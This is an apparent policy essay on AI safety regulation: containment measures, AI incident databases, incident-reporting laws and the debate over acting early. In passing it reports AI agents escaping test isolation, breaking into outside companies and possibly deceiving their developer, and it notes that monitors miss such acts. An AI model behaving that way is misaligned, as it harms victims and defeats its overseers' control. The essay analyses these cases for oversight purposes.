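Some AI measures are close to this. OpenAI described its precautions in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026, and a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives details. OpenAI trains its models on machines with no internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. For research runs, the company can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. An inspector could test the connection and time the halt without any theory of why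 models misbehave.

The table sorts several measures by how much they depend on the model. The sorting is an inference.

| Measure | What someone must know about the model | How to check the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect training machines from the internet | Almost nothing | Try to reach the internet from them |
| Delay unusual bank transfers | Nothing | Attempt one and time it |
| Halt a run on command | Almost nothing | Give the command and time the halt |
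| Limit what an AI agent's account can do | What its task requires | Attempt forbidden actions from the account |
| Block harmful commands | What harmful commands look like | Replay old attacks and invent new ones |
| Monitor the model's written reasoning | Whether the reasoning matches what it does | Compare the reasoning with the actions |
| Train the model to stop when a task is blocked | Whether the training carries over to new situations | Run evaluations, with all the weaknesses above |

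The measures near the top deserve priority for the same reason that Haddon favoured insulation over advice about bare wires. But they have limits that pasteurisation does not, because an AI agent, unlike a microbe, can search for a gap in its isolation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the models in the Hugging Face incident circumvented controls intended to isolate them.

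A model at OpenAI's "Critical" level can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, including the software that isolates it. An engineer building the barrier needs to know how good the model is at getting out, but may not need to know why it would try. Removing a cable is safer in this respect than adding a firewall rule, because a model cannot find a flaw in a connection that doesn't exist. Tests of ability predict a model's behavior poorly, but they are useful for deciding how strong the barrier must be.

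A fast halt helps only after somebody notices the problem. The people running Mythos 5's test learned of its malicious package only months later, so the ability to halt within 35 seconds would have made no difference.

Some harms also can't be blocked by a simple barrier. A power company can keep its controls off the internet and lose little, but a chatbot's harmful messages reach the user by the same route as its helpful ones. The chatbot's company can refuse children as customers or limit the hours of use without understanding the model. But blocking replies that encourage self-harm while allowing kind ones requires judging what the words mean, usually with another AI model, which someone then has to test too.

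## Are AI incidents recorded well enough to base standards on?

Public records of AI incidents can show which kinds of failure happen, but they don't reliably show how often. Most of the records come from newspapers or from companies that chose to disclose an incident. Laws that require reporting are too new or too narrow to have added much.

### What a rate needs

To work out an incident rate, an analyst needs the number of reported incidents, the amount of use, and the share of incidents that anyone reports:

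rate = reports / (amount of use × share reported)

Counts of reported incidents can't show whether the rate of incidents is rising or falling unless we also know how many tasks AI agents do and what share of incidents is reported. Suppose reports of agents damaging files double from 100 to 200 in a year, while the number of tasks agents do triples from 1 million to 3 million. If victims report half of all incidents in both years, the true rate falls by a third, from 200 to 133 per million tasks. But if they report only a quarter in the second year, perhaps because such incidents are no longer news, the rate rises by a third, to 267 per million.

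All three numbers are reliable for road deaths. Few fatal crashes on public roads go unrecorded, and officials estimate the miles driven, so NHTSA can track deaths per mile over decades.

There is no agreed equivalent of the mile for calculating AI incident rates. Counting users gives equal weight to someone who asks ChatGPT for one recipe and someone who talks to it for hours every night. Counting tasks is also misleading, because agents keep taking on longer ones. If an agent causes one incident per 1,000 hours of work and its tasks grow from one hour to ten, it will cause ten times as many incidents per task, even though its hourly rate hasn't changed.

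Developers could publish much better figures than they usually do. In a rare example, Anthropic disclosed a handful of break-ins among about 141,000 test runs, or roughly one in 20,000. That rate applies to hacking tests with the safeguards off, so readers can infer little from it about the agents customers use.

The share of incidents that gets reported is even less certain. The two organisations that Anthropic reached after Claude's break-ins had not noticed them, and a family may never learn that a relative who harmed himself had been talking to a chatbot. Automated monitoring also misses many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents.

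### Two collections of news reports

The AI Incident Database is modelled on aviation's shared accident records, which have helped make flying safer. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), anyone can submit a press article or other public report through a web form, and editors review it before adding it. The database accepts near misses as well as harm, and a submitter needs only a plausible argument that harm occurred.

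On 10 March 2025 the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with one to 58 reports per incident. Most submitters had sent in a single report, but a handful, mainly current or former editors, had sent in hundreds, so the totals may depend on how much time a few people have. By 13 October the database held 1,200 incidents, a rise of about a quarter in seven months that could come from more failures, more use of AI, more press interest or more active editors.

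Unlike aviation, the AI incident database has no professional investigators. Its editors ask companies to explain what went wrong, but have received responses for only 5.8 percent of new incidents since they began asking. Press reports seldom contain enough technical detail for another developer to avoid the same mistake. Richards and colleagues accept this criticism and argue that the database is more useful for studying how companies, victims and lawmakers react to a failure.

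The OECD's monitor does the same job with software. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Two OpenAI language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards (which include near misses) and everything else. The models label each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. The OECD gives two different figures for the number of incidents and hazards found each day, around 10 and 30.

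The OECD's monitor can count a slowly developing story twice, because it gathers articles about an event for four days and is likely to record a later article as a separate event. The OECD also changed its method in November 2024 and is still reclassifying older cases, so a jump in the count around that date may reflect the new method rather than a rise in incidents.

The monitor usefully separates near misses from harm, but it covers only those near misses that reach the news, and a near miss often has no victim to contact a reporter.

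### A method from public health

Public health agencies are used to acting on bad data, because in an epidemic reports arrive late and testing varies from place to place. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies their methods to AI incidents. Co-author Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, so the team has no obvious reason to exaggerate the database's faults.

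They do not try to estimate an exact risk. They ask which of six stages a type of incident has reached:

1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded a case, perhaps because nobody could detect one.
2. Rare occurrence: cases appear now and then.
3. Rapid expansion, unmitigated: incidents grow faster than use.
4. Endemic, unmitigated: the rate settles at a high level.
5. Endemic, mitigated: cases continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
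6. Rare, mitigated: controls work well, though some risk remains.

The paper calls these "phases", but they follow a type of incident over years, while Haddon's follow a single event. Officials can match their response to the stage, from watching for early signs to audits and compulsory reporting. But every stage after the first depends on how the number of incidents compares with the amount of use, so the method still needs a measure of use.

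Abraham and colleagues tried it on self-driving cars because California's records provide a check. Every company that tests such cars on the state's public roads must report collisions within ten days and its total autonomous miles every year. They took 75 self-driving incidents, with 565 reports, from the AI Incident Database for July 2014 to February 2025. There were no incidents in 57 percent of the months.

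The reports appeared 170 days after the event on average. A minority of very late reports must account for much of this, since the curve fitted to the delays implies a median of about 17 days. The database's count of incidents from the latest few months will therefore be lower than its eventual count for those months.

The authors then sorted each month into a stage twice, once from the database and once from California's compulsory reports. The two agreed in 15.3 percent of months, when chance alone would give 9.7 percent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, rescales this so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

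κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The monthly counts hardly moved together either, with a correlation of 0.123. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for late reporting, produced no statistically significant match. (The paper says it compared 85 months, but the period it gives, January 2019 to February 2025, has only 74. The difference seems unlikely to rescue the database, though someone should check it.)

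Part of this mismatch was unavoidable. The database had no incident in 54 percent of the compared months, while California recorded at least one collision in every month, so the two could not have agreed more than 46 percent of the time. They also count different things. California requires companies to report minor collisions that no journalist would write about, while the database includes crashes outside the state and crashes involving Teslas supervised by a human. The result does not show that the database missed serious crashes, but no one could have worked out what the state's reports would show from the database alone.

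California's mileage figures, which cover December 2020 to November 2024, suggest that measuring use can add information that incident counts lack. Incidents in the database stayed roughly level over those years, while incidents per million miles fell. The fall could easily be chance (p = 0.274), so Abraham and colleagues are too confident in concluding that the rate declined.

### Why the authors want expert panels

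Abraham and colleagues decided that statistical models, which use only the counts, are not enough and that specialists should make the final judgement about a stage. Specialists also know, for example, that a company has just expanded into a new city, that a particular car had a human supervisor, or that a government can take a fleet off the road.

One study tested its own approach by excluding Teslas, focusing on California and reading the incident reports. It identified three turning points, which were the first incident involving Waymo's cars in February 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise by June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after a crash in October 2023. Two of these marked the period of greatest risk in the California data.

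This is a weak test because no panel met and the authors had already compared the database with the state's figures. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so that the number of incidents depends on the miles driven. This is plausible, but a regulator would want to check whether it is true. The authors acknowledge that they identified changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was.

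Their second case, deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), has no compulsory reporting and no equivalent of mileage. As a stand-in for use, they took the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In their model, incidents rose sharply relative to this measure in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. Under their scoring rules, those months count as "endemic, mitigated". They chose "unmitigated" instead because nobody had shown that any countermeasure had reduced the problem at its source. This seems sensible, but it means they used judgement, not the data, to decide whether deepfakes were under control.

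### What the law requires companies to report

California's self-driving rule shows that compulsory reports can fill much of the gap, but the laws on frontier AI are narrower. The EU's AI Act requires reports of a "serious incident", defined as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm (current text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

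California's law, SB 53, uses the term "critical safety incident", and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adopts the same definition, as does a law in Illinois. The text of New York's Act (New York State Senate, 2026) lists four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or changes or copies them, and death or bodily injury results.
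- A catastrophic risk materialises. This means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

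| Law | Harm or event | Deadline | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Deadlines for high-risk systems moved to 2027 and 2028 |
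| California, SB 53 | The four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force; annual summaries begin in 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same four kinds | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; annual reports begin in 2028 |

The European Commission had planned for Article 73 to apply from August 2026 and had drafted guidance and a form for it. The amending regulation, in force since 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Cobalt. There probably won't be enough European reports to be useful for some time. Abraham and colleagues note that makers of general-purpose AI will also have to notify regulators of serious incidents.

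*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that three of the four American categories require actual harm, so only the fourth, on deception, can cover a near miss. The table applies the definitions to four events in which nobody is hurt. Its entries are inferences, except for the California official's view.

| Event | EU AI Act | California and New York |
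|---|---|---|
| An AI agent tries to cut off a city's power, and an engineer stops it | No | No, unless the agent also deceived its developer |
| A thief copies a frontier model's weights | Doubtful | No |
| A model in ordinary use tricks its developer and disables monitoring | No, if no harm follows | Yes, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A model escapes from a hacking test and breaks into a company | Unclear, because the Act excludes most testing before release | No, according to a California official |

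The official was Jonathan Snow, of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the state's reports. He told a hearing on 10 August that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Arnold and Llerena think this question is harder to decide. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, and the test was not designed to elicit that deception. It would be harder to show that an attack with limited damage demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. They think the law has the order wrong, because a report is supposed to start an investigation, but a company often cannot establish deception or increased risk without that kind of investigation.

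New York's version eases this a little, because its 72 hours can start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that a reportable incident has occurred. But a deadline that runs from discovery never starts if nobody discovers the incident. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record its agent's breach of the Medicare portal, and California's 15 days would have started only after that.

The reports contain very little information. Under California's statute, as published on Counsel Stack, a company gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Companies do not have to say how many tasks the model had done, so even a complete set of reports could not be used to calculate the rate of incidents per task.

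According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries could mention near misses, but they are confidential.

A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The objection is fair because many trivial reports could hide a serious one. Arnold and Llerena propose brief notices of urgent events and periodic reports on the rest. They also warn that a company may test less carefully if it has to report whatever its tests find. They would therefore set minimum requirements for risk assessments and let companies combine and anonymise their reports.

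Other high-risk industries routinely collect near misses. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system of this kind for AI.

There are no official incident totals yet. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy and says California still has to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack. California may learn more about the attack from this lawsuit than from reporting under SB 53.

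### What companies disclose by choice

Most of what the public knows about misbehaving frontier agents comes from their developers. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases involving its own agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Developers' accounts can describe what an agent did step by step, which newspaper reports usually cannot.

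OpenAI's disclosures are weak as data because the company decided what to look for and what to publish. The cluster of incidents in May and June may mean that its agents behaved worse then, or only that its staff searched those months more thoroughly. Mission Local notes that in early September Reuters linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident from May in which agents hijacked a German website, so the company's disclosures up to that point had been incomplete.

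Outside investigators depend on the company's permission too. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, study the Hugging Face attack, but limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. They could describe the model's behaviour in detail in a Haddon matrix, but would have to leave much of the social environment column blank.

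Voluntary disclosure also makes comparisons between companies unfair. A developer that searches its transcripts thoroughly and publishes what it finds will have more recorded incidents than one that never looks.

### What the records can support

One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen. Richards and colleagues cite a 2022 study that identified 24 sources of risk in a single crash involving Uber's test car in Arizona. The study drew on official investigations, which most AI incidents never get. But even short accounts can reveal a pattern when several share a feature, as with the agents that broke into other systems after they could not finish their tasks. A planner can use that pattern to fill in a matrix or design a test without knowing how common the failure is.

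The records cannot show that one kind of failure is more common than another, and a model's absence from them does not show that it is safe. They are also poor evidence that a safety measure works. Suppose AI agents break into 100 companies a year, and the victims notice and report 20 of the break-ins. A new monitoring system halves the number of break-ins but doubles the share that victims notice and report. There are still 20 reports, so the system appears to have had no effect.

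Abraham and colleagues faced a similar problem. They found that deepfake risk fell sharply after TikTok introduced a policy against deepfakes in August 2020, and that broader measures such as the EU AI Act had no effect or were followed by an increase. But the database recorded hardly any deepfake incidents a month until 2023, so the TikTok result must rest on very few cases. For both results, they measured use by the popularity of some software.

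For self-driving cars, California solved much of this by requiring companies to report collisions and miles driven. A similar rule could require AI developers to report how many times their agents entered a system without permission and how many hours the agents worked. Developers could estimate both from their logs. Unauthorized entries would be harder to count than collisions because, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5, the number of actions a monitor flags can depend heavily on whether it also reads the model's written reasoning. A regulator would therefore also have to specify how companies count these entries.

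## Should lawmakers wait for evidence of harm?

Because incident records are so incomplete, a lawmaker who waits for reliable rates may wait for years. Bengio and colleagues, who described this evidence dilemma, add that the evidence is robust for harm from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity weaknesses, but consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks that depend on future abilities. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. By their account, the coding tasks that AI agents could reliably complete went in one year from those that take a programmer under 10 minutes to those that take about half an hour, so a careful study of last year's agents describes less capable systems than this year's.

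They published this in February 2026. By November, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* could describe some formerly hypothetical risks as "serious, documented concerns", citing models that had exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases. Waiting produced this evidence only because the failures happened.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem of when to regulate a new technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know which changes it needs. By the time they know, factories, habits and other products depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that would be cheap to correct if wrong. He did not conclude that they should always act early.

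The internet is a good example of the risk of waiting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, describes how the internet's designers wrote the first protocols for a small community whose members trusted each other. An early warning came in a 1976 article that counted 339 computer-related crimes, with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 a graduate student released a program that he meant only to count the machines online, and within a day it had compromised 5 to 10 percent of them. The government prosecuted him but left the weaknesses in place. By 2002 so many companies and users relied on the network that it was too late to secure its foundations.

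Bommasani and colleagues accept that the same early decisions also brought "transformative benefits". A strict security rule in 1976 might have kept strangers off the network, and most of the network's value turned out to come from connecting strangers. Nobody can observe the internet that such a rule would have produced.

### The case for waiting

The most developed argument for restraint is *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute paper by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change society gradually, because companies have to build products and reorganise work before a new ability has much effect. They think drastic measures that assume superintelligent AI will be hard to control would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online law journal, paraphrases them as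 saying that safety laws written now "would aim for the wrong targets and solve the wrong problems".

Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to act, by reducing uncertainty and building resilience, meaning defences spread across society. Their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, calls attempts to keep powerful models in few hands "brittle" because they depend on a single chokepoint. It also warns that governments that neglect resilience may be forced into harsher and less effective measures later. A power company can build this kind of resilience without any theory about AI, for example by keeping its controls off the internet.

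Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, would keep the existing rules until researchers understand AI's "marginal risk", the danger it adds beyond that of older computer systems. If a search engine already leads people to a recipe for poison, restricting chatbots will save few lives. Casado's firm invests in AI companies, but marginal risk is a fair test, and Bommasani and colleagues also recommend it.

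Early rules may also be hard to write. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) considers proposals to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces better AI. He asks whether a ban would cover a programmer who uses a coding agent to speed up a training pipeline. Lorica is sceptical of new regulation and thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely, but people who disagree with him still need to answer his question.

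A $5 million safety assessment would hardly trouble the largest developers but could bankrupt a start-up. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a patchwork of differing state laws is costly and confusing, and wants any federal law to replace them. Delaying a product also hurts people who would have benefited from it, and incident databases don't record those losses. The public can also turn against a safety requirement, as it did with the ignition interlock.

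### The case for acting early

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that lawmakers who demand too much evidence before acting make that evidence harder to get. Developers hold much of it and choose what to release. For example, after Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the decisions that had led to it.

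Companies even have a reason not to write down their worries. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later help an opponent in court. The advice is sound, since companies have lost cases because of their own internal documents, as Ford did in a 1981 case about the Pinto's fuel tank. Unless the law requires companies to document dangers, they benefit from not looking for them.

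A clean record can also be misleading. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth, and Casper and colleagues say those successes made it easier for engineers to neglect the warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because even if each flight had a 28 percent chance of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would be about 5 percent (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05).

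Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. By the 1950s several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and tobacco companies' own research supported the link. The companies responded by funding efforts to make the public doubt it. In the United States the first warning on cigarette packets, in 1966, was one mild line, and the weak federal rule overrode stronger efforts by the states. Casper and colleagues find the same tactics in the debates over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They also ask readers to match three calls for more evidence to tobacco, climate change and AI, and the three are hard to tell apart.

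The plea to wait for evidence about AI isn't wrong just because tobacco companies used similar wording, since sometimes the evidence really is missing. Tobacco companies hid strong evidence, so their case supports compulsory disclosure better than it supports acting before evidence exists. A list of warnings that came true also doesn't show how many others did not.

Climate change is a closer match, because scientists predicted much of the damage before anyone could measure it. Bommasani and colleagues report that ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. They conclude that prediction counts as evidence, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm. Physicists could make that prediction because they had a precise theory of chain reactions. No comparable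 theory predicts when an AI agent will break into a power company, but there is a good theory of what a successful break-in would do to the city the company serves, and that may be enough to justify protecting the company's controls.

### Do rules have to follow incidents?

Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, calls the history of high-technology regulation "a path studded with incidents". He reviews published research on cars, aviation, offshore oil and chemicals, and also mentions nuclear power but does not examine it. He argues that weak points in complex technologies are hard to see, and that trade secrets make them harder to see, until something goes wrong and investigators look inside.

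Safety standards do tend to follow disasters. In 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea and killed 167 people, after one shift had failed to pass information to the next. Britain then moved responsibility for offshore safety away from the department that also promoted oil production, and required every platform to have a safety case based on an analysis of its risks. In 2008 the International Civil Aviation Organization began a programme to improve the English of pilots and air traffic controllers, in response to seven accidents between 1976 and 2001 that had killed 1,460 people.

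These cases do not show that the rules had to follow the disasters. Britain modelled its new regime on Norway's existing one. Regulators could also have foreseen, without seven accidents over 25 years, that a pilot and a controller without a good common language might misunderstand each other. In both cases the disaster seems to have supplied political will more than knowledge. Lupo also chose industries with well-known disasters, and a rule that prevented a disaster leaves no famous incident to draw a historian's attention.

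The EU's AI Act fits the pattern less well, because the European Commission drafted it in 2021, when only private groups were collecting reports of AI incidents. Lupo compared the Act's list of high-risk uses with three public databases and found that they matched only loosely. The draft strictly regulated several uses of AI in the courts, although justice accounted for only 11, or 5.6 percent, of the government incidents in one database. The draft left out self-driving cars, which made up nearly 9 percent of the incidents in another database.

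Neither gap proves a mistake. The EU regulates vehicle safety separately, and Lupo suggests that courts have few incidents because they use little AI. News coverage also distorts the comparison. One of the databases was meant to map AI use in general, yet 75 percent of its 430 articles are classed as harmful and only 22 percent as beneficial. Lupo recommends a flexible law that officials can revise as incidents come in, which is close to Collingridge's advice.

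### Where the two sides agree

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, is one of the main papers that Casper and colleagues argue against. It says lawmakers should require a high standard of evidence about the risks before adopting "highly committal" policies. It calls for a list of risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a list of possible policies, and a blueprint matching responses to different conditions.

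Casper and colleagues call these goals "unworkably vague". They also complain that the article did not disclose business ties held by five of its seventeen authors, including a Meta vice president and founders of several AI companies. A note later added to the article says that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but does not name them. Both criticisms are fair, but the blueprint is a better idea than Casper and colleagues acknowledge. If lawmakers agree in advance how they will respond to a certain kind of incident, it is harder for them to change their criteria for acting after one occurs.

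The two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they do it. They accept that poor understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing information. They list fifteen process rules, including a register of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

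Bommasani's group moved toward the same view in 2025, when its seventeen members and three others published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* in the journal *Science*. The paper argues that policy should help produce evidence faster as well as follow it. The three new co-authors all worked on the California report, which recommends transparency, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Hardly anyone in this debate still defends waiting for evidence without trying to collect it.

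However, the distinction between process and substance is too convenient. Casper and colleagues are right that the worst result of a registration rule is some unnecessary paperwork. But a rule that developers must isolate the machines on which they test hacking also limits how they work, so it is a process rule by the paper's definition, and it could be a much greater burden than paperwork. The argument covers documents but doesn't settle whether to require physical or technical barriers, which are the measures most like the car standards.

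Their claim about documents is testable. California's first annual summaries of incident reports are due in 2027. If regulators learn nothing from several years of compulsory reports that they could not have read in the newspapers, the case for starting with process rules will be much weaker.

### How bad would the first failure be?

Car crashes were terrible for families, but they killed only a few people at a time, so the country survived to study them. People who would rather wait for evidence of harm expect AI to follow the same pattern, with small failures giving warning of large ones. The incidents of 2026 partly support this view. Claude's break-ins and the breach of the Medicare portal did limited damage, and the developers then changed their practices. But a small failure is a warning only if someone notices it, and nobody noticed these for weeks or months.

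Waiting is far riskier if the first serious failure is one that nobody can undo. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers, but Bengio and colleagues point out that it cannot recall an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. They add that users can remove such a model's safeguards more easily. If such a model turned out to help amateurs make a biological weapon, it would be too late to recall it. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models without waiting for an attack, because their tests could not rule out this kind of help.

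Narayanan and Kapoor say their predictions can show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. Their position would be harder to defend if severe incidents began to occur without milder ones first, or if banks and power companies invested heavily in defence and still fell behind AI-assisted attackers. Supporters of early action should worry less if severe incidents per hour of work kept falling over several generations of more capable agents, provided outsiders could check the figures.

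### How fast can a rule be corrected?

The cost of a mistaken rule depends heavily on how long it lasts, as a little arithmetic shows. Let *p* be the chance that a danger is real, *h* the harm it would do in the next year, and *c* the yearly cost of a rule that prevents it completely. Suppose that after a year everyone will know whether the danger was real. If lawmakers would then drop an unnecessary rule, acting now is worthwhile when

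*p* × *h* > *c*

With a 5 percent chance of danger and a rule that costs $2 billion a year, the possible harm has to exceed $40 billion. Now suppose that an unnecessary rule would stay in force for 20 years. In the 95 percent of cases where the danger was not real, society pays for 19 more years, so the condition becomes

*p* × *h* > *c* + 0.95 × 19 × *c*

The right-hand side is now $38.1 billion, so the possible harm has to exceed $762 billion. The figures are invented, but in this example a rule that lawmakers can quickly repeal is worth adopting against a possible harm one-nineteenth as large. Irreversible harm strengthens the case for a rule, because *h* then includes the losses of every later year.

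The history of car safety rules suggests that how quickly a faulty rule is corrected depends on who notices the fault. Congress banned the interlock requirement about a year after the device appeared, because everyone with a new car knew about it. NHTSA took more than five years after warning parents about passenger airbags to relax the test that had led to the most forceful ones. Anyone writing an AI rule should therefore worry more about faults that would hurt a few people without others noticing than about faults that would irritate millions of users, because politicians will hear about the second kind.

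Some government action on AI has been easy to reverse. In 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" while officials assessed what it could do, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #77*. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, so if the worry was groundless, the mistake delayed the public release only briefly.

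Supporters of strong rules also fear being stuck with a bad law. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that passing it could forestall stronger regulation later. The mild cigarette warning of 1966 forestalled stronger state regulation in much the same way. An expiry date or a compulsory review would help with both fears by forcing lawmakers to reopen the law, whether it is too weak or too strict.

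### Who has to prove what?

When the evidence is unclear, whether a model can be released depends on who has the burden of proof. The developer can release it if the government must first prove that it is dangerous, but not if the developer must first prove that it is safe.

Anthropic's draft bill would have limited official action against advanced models to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the bill after safety advocates objected that this limit would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The limit would put a heavy burden on the government, because a regulator would find it hard to show that a danger is imminent when most of the evidence is in the developer's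 own logs.

Reversing the burden of proof completely does not work either, because no number of clean tests proves that a model is safe. A law that demanded such proof would ban every model or, more likely, lead officials to accept weaker evidence without specifying what it was. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, came to think that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". He preferred to ask what was reasonable in the circumstances. That is a sensible question, but it gives engineers and inspectors very little guidance.

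Governments should instead require more evidence for rules that place a greater burden on developers. They should need little evidence to make developers keep logs, more to require an expensive barrier, and a great deal to ban a model. When a developer holds the relevant data, it is fair to make the developer produce them. For example, a company that says its agents do not need a safeguard could be required to show how often they have tried to do what the safeguard prevents.

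Somebody independent then has to judge the answer, and independent experts are scarce. Lupo warns that regulators of complex technologies often depend on the companies they regulate, because only the companies have the technical knowledge. AI regulators may be moving toward the same dependence. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report and helped write *Trust but Verify*, now works at Anthropic. *Trust but Verify* also had an adviser who has joined OpenAI and another writer who went to the California emergency office that receives the incident reports.

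## What kinds of AI standard can be written now?

Lawmakers can already draft most kinds of AI rule. The main exception is the performance standard, the kind NHTSA has relied on most. A performance standard needs a test and a pass mark, and nobody has agreed on either for most AI harms. Lawmakers need much less evidence to require a developer to publish a safety plan, or to let a government switch off a dangerous model.

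### Safety plans

A rule that requires a plan takes the least evidence to write, because the developer has to work out what the plan contains. Car regulation offers only a weak precedent. The 1966 Act focused on results and did not ask manufacturers for plans, though in 2017 NHTSA invited developers of automated cars to publish voluntary safety self-assessments.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the resulting safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company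 will get around oversight. Most of these belong in the pre-event row of the matrix, under the model and its two environments.

SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds rather than setting a level of safety that every model must reach. A company can change its thresholds if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a company breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company with this duty. The penalty gives lawyers a reason to keep promises vague, because a promise to respond "appropriately" is much harder to break than a promise to halt a run within a minute.

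The framework has to cover only catastrophic risk, which the law defines as it does in its rules on incident reports. The definition excludes information that people can already get elsewhere in much the same form, so the law now includes the idea of marginal risk.

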